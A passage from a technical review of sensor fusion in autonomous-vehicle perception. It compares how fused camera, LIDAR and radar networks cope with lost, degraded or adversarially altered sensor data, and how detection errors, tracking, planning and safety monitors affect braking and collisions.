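Camera data can do little to correct for a LIDAR that has rotated relative to the car, because the network relies on the LIDAR to locate objects. A rotated camera is easier to correct for. Narayanan and colleagues rotated the cameras by 1 degree and moved them 10 centimetres, leaving the LIDAR in place. MambaFusion lost 5.3 points of NDS without its realignment module and 3.2 with it. At half a degree, which the researchers consider a realistic amount of drift, the losses were 2.4 and 1.4 points.

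### Losing a whole sensor

Several networks from 2025 and 2026 are designed to keep working after a sensor is lost completely. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) builds on BEVFusion, which scored only 1.1 mAP with cameras alone because the layers after the fusion step had never been trained on an empty LIDAR map.

Essl and colleagues' replacement, SB-BEVFusion, averages the camera and LIDAR maps instead of joining them into a longer list. If one map is missing, the network passes the other to the same later layers. They trained these layers on a mixture of fused, camera-only and LIDAR-only maps. They compared SB-BEVFusion with UniBEV, an earlier network that builds both maps in the same way so that either can be used without the other.

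Two other new networks, ReliFusion and MambaFusion, weight the sensors by their estimated reliability. MambaFusion's developers also hid a sensor at random in 15% of its training. The Post Fusion Stabilizer from Dong and colleagues is a small add-on that corrects the merged map of an existing network, so developers don't have to retrain the network.

The table lists the published mAP scores. CMT's camera-only score comes from a test by its developers, and its score without cameras comes from a test by Dong and colleagues. The MambaFusion scores are calculated from Narayanan and colleagues' report that it kept 67.3% of its normal score without LIDAR and 85.2% without cameras.

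| Network | Both sensors | LIDAR lost | All cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0 | not tested |
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 |
| CMT, trained with hidden sensors | 70.3 | 38.3 | 62.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| ReliFusion | 70.6 | 24.6 | not tested |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |
| BEVFusion with the stabilizer | 69.5 | not tested | 63.8 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 50.4 | 63.8 |

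The rows come from different laboratories, whose results don't always agree. Without cameras, BEVFusion scored 56.4 in tests by Essl and colleagues and 62.6 in tests by Dong and colleagues, who blanked the images. Sadeghian and colleagues give a score of 12.4 without LIDAR for a different network, also called BEVFusion, by Liang and colleagues.

Whether these networks meet the surviving-sensor criterion depends on which single-sensor detector they are compared with. Yu and colleagues used DETR3D's score of 34.9 as the threshold for LIDAR loss. CMT and MambaFusion meet it, UniBEV barely does, and ReliFusion and SB-BEVFusion do not. Newer camera-only detectors score much higher, and no fused network in the table matches StreamPETR's 55.0 or Foundation4D's 60.9 after losing its LIDAR.

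The gap between the fused and single-sensor networks is smaller when the cameras are lost. The LIDAR-only version of TransFusion scores 65.1 on the validation set, according to Zhao and colleagues. Without cameras, SB-BEVFusion scores 0.6 lower, and MambaFusion and the stabilized BEVFusion score 1.3 lower. Differences this small hardly matter, but the ranking of the fused networks depends on which sensor is lost. SB-BEVFusion, which scores best without cameras, is among the worst without LIDAR.

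MambaFusion has made the most progress. Without LIDAR, it loses about a third of its mAP, whereas TransFusion lost all of it. Narayanan and colleagues say this preserves "essential safety margins", but their evidence doesn't establish that, because mAP doesn't measure whether the remaining detections include the objects a car must brake for.

SARFusion, which sends each candidate object to a camera, LIDAR or fusion branch, should do well here. Zhao and colleagues show that its router sends most candidates to the camera branch when the LIDAR fails, and most to the LIDAR branch when the cameras fail. They don't report how many objects the network finds in either case, so SARFusion can't be checked against the criterion. Its performance depends heavily on the router, since three branches without one scored 52.4 on undamaged data, compared with 70.7 for the fusion branch alone.

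Total loss of a sensor's data is probably the easiest failure for a car to handle. The car's computer can tell that the sensor has stopped sending data and could switch to a standby detector trained on the other sensor, which would meet the criterion by definition. A driverless car could also pull over. A sensor that keeps sending data, some of which are wrong, is harder to handle.

### When a bad sensor is worse than none

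Tests by Dong and colleagues allow a direct comparison between missing and degraded camera data. The researchers blanked all six cameras, then restored them and simulated either heavy raindrops on the lenses or very low light. The LIDAR data were intact throughout. The table shows mean average precision (mAP).

| Network | All data intact | No cameras | Raindrops on lenses | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
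| BEVFusion | 69.2 | 62.6 | 60.0 | 58.8 |
| UniBEV | 65.3 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 62.0 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| MoME | 72.1 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 44.6 |
| SparseFusion | 70.5 | 55.4 | 60.4 | 55.9 |
| DeepInteraction | 68.9 | 53.7 | 54.4 | 58.8 |
| BEVFusion with the stabilizer | 69.5 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

Four of the six original networks did worse with dark images than with no images. One was MoME, a 2025 network designed to keep working when sensors fail. Like SARFusion, it routes each candidate object to one of several specialised decoders. MoME scored highest with the cameras blanked but lowest in low light, where its score was 19 points lower. This is probably because it can detect a missing camera but still uses dark images.

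The stabilizer removes most of this penalty for BEVFusion. Its low-light score is within a point of its score without cameras, so poor camera images now lower its score about as much as missing ones. The improvement may be partly due to training that included simulated raindrops and low light.

A damaged LIDAR can reduce detection scores more than a missing one. CMT scored 38.3 with no LIDAR in its developers' test, but 32.6 when Dong and colleagues left it only a few LIDAR beams. UniBEV scored 35.0 with no LIDAR and 25.6 with a few beams. These comparisons use results from different laboratories, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but both networks apparently kept relying on LIDAR data when ignoring it would have worked better.

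Some of the worst faults are in software. Detection networks normally merge several successive LIDAR scans after correcting them for the car's own movement. nuScenes-C, a benchmark that applies about 20 simulated corruptions to nuScenes, includes errors in that correction. Narayanan and colleagues list results in which these errors cut the LIDAR-only CenterPoint from 59.3 to 11.0 mAP and TransFusion from 66.4 to 9.0. DETR3D, which doesn't use LIDAR, would still score 34.7, and MambaFusion scored 51.0 despite the errors.

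MambaFusion handles most single-sensor faults well. Noise in the camera images lowered its score by about one point or less, and random noise in the LIDAR measurements lowered it by 5 to 12 points. It lost 8.4 points in simulated fog and 9.7 in simulated snow, which degrade data from both sensors. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that their method gains little when both sensors degrade together, a common-cause problem that also limits separate detectors.

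Averaged over the corruptions in nuScenes-C, MambaFusion lost 8.55% of its mAP, and RoboFusion, an earlier robust network, lost 8.58%. MambaFusion scores higher on corrupted data mainly because it scores higher on clean data.

### Whether simulated fog, snow and dirt predict the real thing

All these weather results depend on simulators. In MultiCorrupt, the fog model shortens the LIDAR's range, weakens its returns and adds matching fog to the images. The snow model treats snowflakes as opaque spheres and calculates how wet ground reflects the laser. The physics is reasonable, but a simulation is useful for predicting failures only if its errors are small compared with the effects it is used to measure.

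Results for simulated snow differ between two benchmarks. TransFusion kept 95% of its mAP in the snow of nuScenes-C but only 75% of its NDS in the snow of MultiCorrupt. Since mAP usually falls faster than NDS, the gap would probably be wider if both benchmarks reported the same metric. They simulate snow with different methods and severities, and MultiCorrupt goes up to a snowfall of 70 millimetres an hour, so both figures could be right for some kind of snow. Neither figure predicts performance in a particular real snowfall. The results for fog are closer, with TransFusion keeping 81% of its mAP in nuScenes-C and 75% of its NDS in MultiCorrupt.

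Published comparisons on the same simulator aren't always reliable either. Zhao and colleagues report that SARFusion scored 69.2 in nuScenes-C fog, 7.8 points ahead of its nearest rival, CMT, at 61.4. Dong and colleagues give CMT 66.3 in the same fog. Zhao and colleagues list 66.3 as CMT's score in strong sunlight, and two more of CMT's scores seem to be swapped between the papers in a similar way, so one of the teams has probably mixed up its columns. If CMT scored 66.3 in fog, SARFusion's lead over it would be 2.9 points, and its lead over MoME and the stabilized BEVFusion, both at 67.9, would be 1.3. In snow, SARFusion's 64.8 is behind RoboFusion's 67.1, which Zhao and colleagues don't include.

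Real recordings provide a few checks on the simulated results. Simulated rain in nuScenes-C widens BEVFusion's lead over CenterPoint, though only from 9.2 to 10.0 points. Real rain in nuScenes also widens the lead.

Darkness seems to harm detection more in real driving than in simulation. Dong and colleagues drove a car with one forward camera and a 32-beam LIDAR around a city and tested their networks on 200 frames from day and night. BEVFusion scored 32.9 by day and 24.1 at night, a drop of 27%. Its score fell 15% in their most severe simulation of low light, and its NDS fell only 3% under MultiCorrupt's simulated darkness. The comparison is only suggestive, because the real night drives also differed from the day drives in their streets and traffic, and 200 frames is a small sample. Adding the stabilizer, which was trained only on simulated faults, raised the night score to 29.2. Training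 on simulated faults can therefore help with real ones, even if the simulated faults differ from them in severity.

BEVFusion scored 32.9 in clear daylight on a different car, less than half its 69.2 on nuScenes. Moving the network to a car with fewer cameras, without retraining, lowered its score more than almost any simulated fault in the same study. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the reduced set of sensors, although unfamiliar streets and a different LIDAR position may also have contributed.

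To simulate dirt on a camera lens realistically, Yu and colleagues sprayed mud on a transparent film, laid the film over a lens and photographed a white background. The spots therefore have the soft edges of real mud that is too close to be in focus. The researchers then cut out the spots and pasted them onto other images, but this method leaves out the glare that low sun causes on a dirty lens.

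One study concluded that networks cope better with a black image than with a dirty one. That holds when one camera is black, but not when five are. DETR3D scored about 28 on average with one camera missing, 14.3 with dirty lenses and 3.3 with five cameras missing. The mud seems to have covered all six cameras, and if so, one black image is a weak comparison.

The simulated LIDAR failures are less realistic because Yu and colleagues removed the points from objects at random, whereas a real LIDAR misses particular objects, such as a black car in the rain. Tracking would easily fill random gaps in successive scans, but a black car may stay invisible to the LIDAR until it is very close.

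Recordings from real fog and snow exist, including the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset. Beemelmanns and colleagues preferred to simulate weather on nuScenes because such datasets cover few scenarios and differ a lot from the networks' training data. Simulation makes the comparison between networks cleaner but remains untested against real weather. None of the studies of new fusion networks described here scored its network in real fog or snow. Their weather results are good evidence about which designs depend too heavily on one sensor, but they don't reliably show how many road users a car would miss in a real storm.

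### Deliberate tampering

Mud lands on a lens by chance, but an attacker can search for the input that the network handles worst. People sometimes present fusion as a defence because the attacker would have to fool two sensors instead of one.

Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, tested that idea by altering the camera images and leaving the LIDAR data intact. In tests on fusion models, mAP fell from 82.4 to 35.3. The starting score is higher than any network reaches on the whole of nuScenes, so the scenes must have been easier than average. The 47-point drop is still large compared with the gain of about 5 points from adding cameras to a LIDAR detector in the comparison of one design with different sensors.

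The LIDAR data hadn't changed, so a LIDAR-only detector would have been unaffected. The error must have entered through the camera and spread through the merged features to the final boxes. This is the strongest evidence that a deep fusion network doesn't stop one sensor's errors from affecting its output. It also shows that a network that handles ordinary camera faults well may still be vulnerable to crafted ones. BEVFusion lost less than 7 points when all six cameras were blanked, because a blank image gives the network no evidence for anything, while a crafted image can give it false evidence.

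Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, studied cameras fused with radar instead of LIDAR. They tested five networks on nuScenes, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances, with eight kinds of altered images and three kinds of altered radar data. They altered the data from one sensor at a time and assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the network's internals.

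Altering the images lowered detection scores much more than altering the radar data. The better of the two object detectors, CRN, fell from 47.3 to about 35 mAP under the strongest blur, and moderate blur lowered its score nearly as much. When Zhou and colleagues removed 70% of the radar points, CRN's score fell from 57.5 to 55.9, and when they added false points equal to half the original number, it fell to 53.7. The starting scores differ between the two sets of tests, so only the size of each fall is comparable.

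Zhou and colleagues say the difference arises because these networks mostly find objects in the images first and then keep only the radar points that fit. This filtering removes many false points, but it also means that radar can't restore an object the camera has lost. Networks that fuse cameras with LIDAR rely more on the LIDAR. In both cases, ordinary faults do the most harm when they affect the sensor the network relies on more.

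The camera results probably reflect the loss of a camera more than deception. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images. Under the strongest version of nearly every kind of blur, CRN's score fell to about 35 and that of the other detector, RADIANT, to about 27, each a loss of roughly a quarter. DETR3D also lost about a quarter of its score when Yu and colleagues removed its front camera. Heavy blur seems to have made the front camera useless, leaving the networks with the other five. If so, Zhou and colleagues' study shows that radar didn't make up for a missing camera, but it is less clear evidence than Cheng and colleagues' study that errors spread from one sensor to another.

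Tampering with recorded images is much easier than tampering with a moving car. On the road, an altered scene has to fool the network as distance, angle and light change, and for long enough that tracking can't make up for the missed detections. Cheng and colleagues tried to address part of this problem by designing changes that someone could place in the physical world. Some of Zhou and colleagues' image alterations imitate effects that earlier researchers had produced on real cameras. Still, the camera-radar study applied all of its alterations in software and measured detection scores, not the behaviour of a car.

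These objections are good reasons to doubt that such attacks will cause many crashes, especially since anyone who wants to cause a crash has simpler ways to do it. They are weaker as objections to the point about design, because one sensor's errors can spread through a fused network even if no one ever attacks a car this way.

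## How a detection error reaches the brakes

A missed object causes a crash only if it makes the car keep its speed or path when it should have changed them. The tracking, prediction and planning software between the detector and the brakes can compensate for an error or make it worse, so two detectors with the same mean average precision (mAP) can produce very different driving.

### What the software does with each error

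| Error | Tracking | Prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Fills a short gap in an existing track, but can't help if the detector never found the object | Has nothing to predict | Plans as if the road were clear |
| Late detection | Starts a track with no history, so the first speed estimates are poor | Makes a rough guess at first | Brakes harder, perhaps with too little room |
| Flicker between frames | Bridges short gaps, but drops the track after long ones | Loses the speed estimate when the track restarts | Brakes late, or brakes and releases repeatedly |
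| Wrong class | May start a new track when the class changes | Assumes the wrong typical movement | Usually still avoids an object in its path |
| Wrong position or speed | Averages out random errors but keeps systematic ones | Carries a speed error forward, so it grows with time | Stops too late, or expects the object to be out of the way |
| Phantom object | Removes brief phantoms but keeps persistent ones | Predicts the movement of nothing | Brakes or swerves for nothing |

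Assigning an object the wrong class is often harmless. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian who is really a cyclist. Class matters more when the person isn't yet in the car's path, because the software may predict that a pedestrian at the kerb will wait and a cyclist will keep moving. If the tracker matches boxes only within a class, a label that flips between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" also restarts the track and its speed estimate.

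Speed errors matter most for people who are about to cross. In CrossRay3D's benchmark results, the average speed error was 0.79 metres per second for the camera-only version and 0.23 for the LIDAR-only version. Over two seconds, those errors shift the predicted position by about 1.6 metres and 0.5 metres respectively. With an error of 1.6 metres, a car may predict that a pedestrian will be beside the lane when she will be in it. LIDAR's better speed estimates may therefore help a car brake in time even for objects that the cameras also detect.

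### What a late detection costs

In the earlier example of the woman at the bus, the car stopped in time if it braked at once. Real systems need time to process the data, plan and build up brake pressure. If this takes half a second, the stopping distance from speed v with braking a is

D = 0.5v + v² / (2a)

For the car in that example, travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared, D is 23 metres. If the detector finds the woman at a shorter distance d, the car hits her at a speed of √(2a(D − d)), as long as it has begun to brake before it reaches her.

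| Distance at detection | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 23 m | Stops just in time |
| 22 m | 13 km/h |
| 20 m | 22 km/h |
| 15 m | 35 km/h |
| 10 m | 45 km/h |

The first lost metre adds 13 km/h to the impact speed, whereas the five metres between 15 and 10 add only 10 km/h. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so a small delay raises the impact speed most when the car would otherwise have only just stopped. A miss at 60 metres makes no difference if the detector finds the woman by 30 metres.

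### Confirming and coasting

Trackers usually wait for *track confirmation* before passing on a new detection. This might require the detector to find the object in three frames in a row. If a phantom appears at a given spot in 1% of frames, at random, it will pass this test in about one in a million three-frame sequences. But confirmation does little against a phantom that a metal plate or reflective sign produces in every frame.

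The rule also delays the reaction to real objects. Two extra frames take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. If the woman steps out exactly 23 metres ahead, the car now hits her at 21 km/h instead of stopping.

Planners can reduce this trade-off by braking gently while they wait. Braking at 2 metres per second squared for those 0.2 seconds slows the car by only 1.4 km/h, so if the object turned out to be a phantom, few passengers or following drivers would notice. If the woman is real, the impact speed falls from 21 to 17 km/h.

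When the detector loses a confirmed object, the tracker keeps the track for a while and estimates the object's position from its last known speed, which is called *coasting*. Longer coasting covers longer gaps in detection, but it also prolongs braking for false detections and for people who have already left the road. The position estimate also gets worse the longer the tracker coasts. If a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second stops as the detector loses her, the tracker places her 0.7 metres from her real position half a second later.

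If a detection gap lasts longer than the coasting time, the tracker has to confirm the object again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured the effect on a highway. When the car ahead vanished from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as new on its return and began emergency braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The following car crashed in 27.3% of runs. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the distance to the car ahead fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the error.

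### Why a 10% miss rate can be harmless or dangerous

Suppose a detector running at ten frames per second misses 10% of the pedestrians in each frame, on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses a given pedestrian for five frames in a row (half a second) is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The tracker easily fills shorter gaps. But if the detector always misses the same one in ten pedestrians, the chance is 1 in 10.

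Most real detectors fall in between. A simple model of them is a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame. If q is the chance that a gap continues into the next frame, the average gap lasts 1/(1 − q) frames, and the chance of missing the object in n particular consecutive frames is 0.1 × qⁿ⁻¹.

| Misses | Average gap | Missed for 0.5 s | Missed for 1 s |
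|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.11 s | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Slightly persistent | 0.2 s | 1 in 160 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Very persistent | 1 s | 1 in 15 | 1 in 26 |
| Permanent | No end | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

Repeated frames, like a second sensor, add redundancy only when they aren't affected by whatever caused the miss. Random noise changes from frame to frame, but black paint, darkness and an unusual posture don't. A second sensor is therefore most valuable when it detects objects that the first one persistently misses. If fusion raises recall mainly by filling brief gaps in detection, it adds little beyond what a good tracker could do.

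Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues used this kind of Markov chain to test the effect of persistence. They ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator, where the car followed another vehicle at 7, 10 or 15 metres per second until both reached a red light. They repeatedly deleted the other vehicle from the list of detected objects, varying how often it disappeared and for how long, and ran each setting at least 30 times. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. Gap length had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

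In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road and the software detected her in every frame, which would earn a perfect score on a detection benchmark. But the tracker kept losing her and starting a new track. As the chance of losing the track approached 50% per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed or predict her path, and it didn't brake. The researchers copied this fault from Uber's fatal 2018 crash, which the section on crash investigations covers.

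Random position errors of up to 12% of the distance had little effect on safety in the same scenario, although smaller errors made the car's behaviour more consistent. When the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, the car failed even with perfect detections, so the planning caused the failure.

### Simulating errors learned from real sensors

Those gaps and offsets were artificial. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) instead learned the errors from real recordings, which let them compare sensor sets. A perception error model (PEM) is a statistical model that takes the true objects around a car and returns what its perception software would report.

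Researchers replayed the nuScenes drives through Apollo's perception software with three sets of sensors: the front camera alone, the LIDAR alone, and camera, LIDAR and radar together. They divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings. For each zone and degree of occlusion, they estimated how often the software gained or lost an object and how far out of place its boxes were. Apollo then drove through three simulated scenarios 500 times with each of the resulting error models. The table shows how often the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or other vehicle, which the researchers considered as serious as a collision.

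| Scenario | Camera only | LIDAR only | Camera, LIDAR and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Car approaches a slower vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera-only system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but it placed her so far from her true position that the planner didn't predict a collision. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that position errors matter little, but the camera's errors were probably much larger, and the model also included a systematic offset for each zone, which doesn't average out over time. The detection rate didn't reflect these errors because a box up to 10 metres from the real object counted as a detection.

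The camera did better in the combined scenario because the slower vehicle made Apollo drive more slowly.

These results are strong evidence that LIDAR outperforms this single-camera system, but that system is much weaker than the best camera-only detectors described earlier. The results show no benefit from fusion over LIDAR alone, because the scenarios were too easy to reveal a difference. Even zero failures in 500 runs rules out only a failure rate above about 0.6% per encounter, at 95% confidence. The model never produces phantom objects, so it can't show whether adding a sensor causes needless braking. The nuScenes dataset is labeled only twice a second, so it gives the model little information about detection gaps shorter than half a second.

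### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Simulating thousands of drives for every new detector is slow. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score that works on recorded data. They trained a neural network on over a million vehicle paths from nuScenes to predict where a car will drive in the next four seconds, given the map and the objects around it. To score a detector, they run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much its prediction changes:

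PKL = Σ over future times of KL(plan with true objects ‖ plan with detected objects)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of each true probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the other probability. PKL is zero for a perfect detector and rises as the plans diverge.

Suppose, to simplify, that the planner can only stop or drive on. With a pedestrian ahead, it gives stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses her, this falls to 5%, and the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. If the detector misses a parked car behind, the probability of stopping might change to 88%, for a KL divergence of 0.002. mAP would penalise both misses similarly.

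Philion and colleagues then chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS, the nuScenes score, ranked two sets of detection errors in opposite order of danger. They asked online workers which set was more dangerous, and 79% of the 730 answers matched PKL's ranking. Comments from some workers suggest that they hadn't fully understood the task.

The worst error in a leading detector, as ranked by PKL, was a phantom object directly in front of the car, which made the planner predict a stop. Phantoms were generally most harmful on the car's likely path. PKL measures how much the plan changes, but not whether the change is dangerous or only unpleasant. In the simplified example, a phantom that raises the probability of stopping from 5% to 90% scores about 2.0, nearly as much as missing a pedestrian.

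PKL scores also depend on the planner used to compute them. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which introduced a similar score, warns that results are comparable only if they come from the same planner. A detector tuned for one company's cautious planner might score badly with another company's planner.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes to measure the effort a car would need to avoid a collision after each error. For the woman at the bus, a car that detects her at 20 metres must brake at 7.4 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on dry asphalt. If it detects her at 15 metres, it must brake at 12, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. SToRe3D's separate score for the road users that matter to the car's plans has a similar purpose.

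All these scores are *open loop*, meaning they judge a single output against a recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the car's actions change what it encounters next, so it can recover from an error or make it worse. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) used closed-loop tests to count both missed braking and needless hard braking. It simulated a car with one front camera on 155 routes, three times each, and compared ways of choosing which parts of the image to examine closely. The best method placed hypothetical objects in the planner's input to find where a real object would change the plan. It caused fewer needless hard brakings than any other detection method, and significantly fewer missed brakings than low-resolution processing of the whole image. It had 2 preventable collisions in 465 runs and full-resolution processing had 6, but these are too few collisions to compare the two methods.

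### Changing the sensors and driving again

The most direct test of fusion is to compare how well the same system drives with different sensors. *LEAD* (2025) did this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, training a network called TFv6 three times for each sensor set, with different random starting points. The driving score is the share of the route the car completes multiplied by a penalty for infractions, such as collisions and running red lights. The table gives the scores with cameras covering all directions.

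| Sensors | Score on long routes | Score on short routes | Short routes without infractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 43 ± 1 | 91.6 | 79.5% |
| Cameras and LIDAR | 52 ± 7 | 94.7 | 85.6% |
| Cameras and radar | 52 ± 1 | 94.2 | 85.3% |
| All three | 54 ± 5 | 95.0 | 84.3% |

In this simulator, adding either LIDAR or radar to the cameras raised the score on long routes by about 9 points, and using all three made little further difference. LIDAR's gain is less certain because its results varied more between training runs. The similar gains suggest that the cameras mainly lacked direct measurements of distance or speed.

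Other changes mattered at least as much. Better training examples raised the score of an earlier version, TFv5, from 23 to 34 with the same sensors. The camera-only TFv6 also scored far higher than the original TFv5, which had cameras and LIDAR. In a simulated town not seen in training, TFv6 with all three sensors completed only 40% of the route distance on average. The table doesn't show how much LIDAR reduced crashes, because it doesn't separate collisions from other infractions.

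The short routes come from a benchmark called Bench2Drive. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the benchmark's default controller can replace a network's own steering with a turn towards the next point on the route. A three-point difference on Bench2Drive is therefore weak evidence about sensors.

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (2026) tested sensor faults in the CARLA driving simulator. On each of 36 routes, the researchers applied one fault, such as mud, darkness or a missing wedge of the laser scan, to every frame. They compared several networks with their own, VG-SAF, which estimates how reliable each part of the camera and LIDAR data is and gives less weight to the unreliable parts.

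| Driving network | Camera damaged | LIDAR damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the damaged sensor | 18.4 | 16.8 | Not applicable |
| Fusion with equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Fusion with equal weights scored no better than a network that had only the damaged sensor, even though the fused network also had a working one. Similarly, in the detection results in the previous section, bad camera images were sometimes worse than none. VG-SAF's lead over TransFuser, an earlier fusion network from the same family as TFv6, shows that the merging method can matter as much as the extra sensor. But the study didn't report scores with both sensors intact or for a network with only an undamaged sensor, so it is unclear whether VG-SAF meets the standard that a fused system should never do worse than its surviving sensor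 alone.

Results from real cars are rarer. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco altered live sensor data in a Volkswagen driving at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. They tested a camera network that steers directly from images and, separately, a LIDAR system with detection, planning and control modules. They had also measured the effect of each alteration on recorded data, so they could check whether those offline scores predicted failures on the road.

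Offline errors were poor predictors of failures on the road. For the LIDAR system, the rank correlation between detections lost offline and failures on the road was 0.40. For the camera network, the correlation between steering error and failures was 0.56, but none of the five alterations that looked worst offline were among the five worst on the road. Randomly thinning the point cloud removed about a quarter of the LIDAR detections, yet the car completed the route. Impulse noise removed fewer than 4% of them, but the car failed at every noise severity.

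Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that flicker explains such cases, because they saw parked vehicles disappear and reappear between frames in the LIDAR runs. Phantom detections added by the noise are another possible explanation. The offline score would have missed them because it counted only how many of the original detections survived.

The same study provides some evidence that training on simulated faults helps with real ones. The original camera network completed 1 of 12 runs in real mud, raindrops, low sun and wet conditions. After further training on artificially altered images, it completed all 12. Training and testing took place on the same street, though in different seasons.

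Planning also limits what better detection can achieve. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) connected several detectors to two planners and ran 16-second driving simulations from recorded scenes. Even with perfect object lists, one planner succeeded in 89.7% of cases and the other in 56.8%. Improving the detector helped the better planner in every comparison, mainly by preventing collisions, but helped the weaker planner with only some of the detectors.

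### Monitors that slow or stop the car

If a car detects that its perception is unreliable, it can slow down, pull over or stop. The simplest monitors check whether data are arriving at all. The controller in *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) has a watchdog for out-of-date LIDAR data and a rule that overrides the plan when the clearance around the vehicle becomes too small. These checks catch a frozen sensor or an obstacle that the planner has failed to account for, but not a pedestrian who is missing from an up-to-date scan.

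A car that stopped for every perception error would hardly move. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore developed a monitor that raises an alarm only if an error makes the car's plan riskier. Suppose the radar detects an obstacle ahead, the camera detector doesn't, and the fusion software discards the radar detection as false. The monitor constructs an alternative scene that includes the obstacle and predicts many possible futures for both scenes. It then estimates

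R = P(B > θ, given A ≤ θ)

where A is the risk in the scene as the car perceives it, B is the risk in the alternative scene, and θ is a threshold that almost all the predicted risks in the perceived scene stay below. A high R means that the plan looks safe only because of the suspected error. If another car really is cutting in dangerously and the software has detected it correctly, the risk is high in both scenes and the monitor doesn't blame perception.

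Antonante and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 simulated scenarios built from recorded drives, with faults that included missed objects, phantom objects, wrong speeds and wrong traffic-light states. It raised an alarm in 22 of the 24 scenarios that ended in a collision, on average 4.7 seconds beforehand, and in 5 of the 76 that didn't. An older method that assumes the worst about every road user raised an alarm in 23 of the collision scenarios, but also in about 70 of the others.

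These are good results for one part of a monitor. The researchers assumed that other software had already detected the fault, and they made the alternative scenes by adding small errors to the true positions of objects. In a real car, the monitor needs at least one part of the perception system to be right. If fog hides a pedestrian from every sensor, the monitor finds no disagreement and raises no alarm. A deep fusion network makes errors harder to catch because it outputs one list of objects, so the monitor has to compare that list with a separate detector's output or check it for inconsistencies over time.

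Networks such as VG-SAF can also estimate their own reliability. VG-SAF's uncertainty signal at least tripled for 12 of the 13 simulated faults but hardly changed when the camera's colours shifted. With 90% of the image damaged, the average weight of the camera features fell only from 0.50 to 0.38, still above the LIDAR's 0.34. When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight rose, because the network compares the sensors with each other and the LIDAR looked worse.

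A car can slow down in poor conditions without knowing which sensor is wrong. At 30 km/h, the car in the stopping example needs 10 metres to stop instead of 23, so if it detects an obstacle 20 metres away, it can stop with 10 metres to spare. *LEAD* builds this caution into the simulated expert driver that TFv6 imitates, which slows down at night and in heavy rain. Like Mobileye's proposal for fog, this doesn't help with a hazard the software has no reason to expect, such as a black car on a clear day. Stopping in a fast lane can also cause a crash.

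### Networks that go straight to a plan

End-to-end networks, which turn sensor data into a driving plan, change where errors can occur. Many still produce bounding boxes as an intermediate output, but the plan doesn't have to depend on them. A faint sign of a pedestrian can therefore slow the car even if it is too weak to pass a detector's threshold. Training can also concentrate on the objects that affect driving.

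In end-to-end driving systems, detecting an object doesn't guarantee a sensible response. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined cases in which end-to-end planners chose a path that would have hit another vehicle. Depending on the planner, the network had detected the vehicle in 71% to 85% of these cases and missed it in 10.6% to 20.7%. Better detection alone would therefore prevent only a minority of these collisions. However, the study counted a vehicle as detected even if its predicted box was up to 2 metres out of place, so some of the other collisions may also have begun with perception errors. For one planner, UniAD, the study's own monitor caught only 12.5% of the collisions with undetected vehicles.

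*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) studied the gap between perceiving an obstacle and braking for it in driving models that also reason in language. The researchers placed a stationary vehicle in the path of a simulated car in 24 reconstructions of real scenes. Front collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five, even though the model could replan repeatedly as it approached. Adding sensors may not help a network that already has evidence of an obstacle and drives on.

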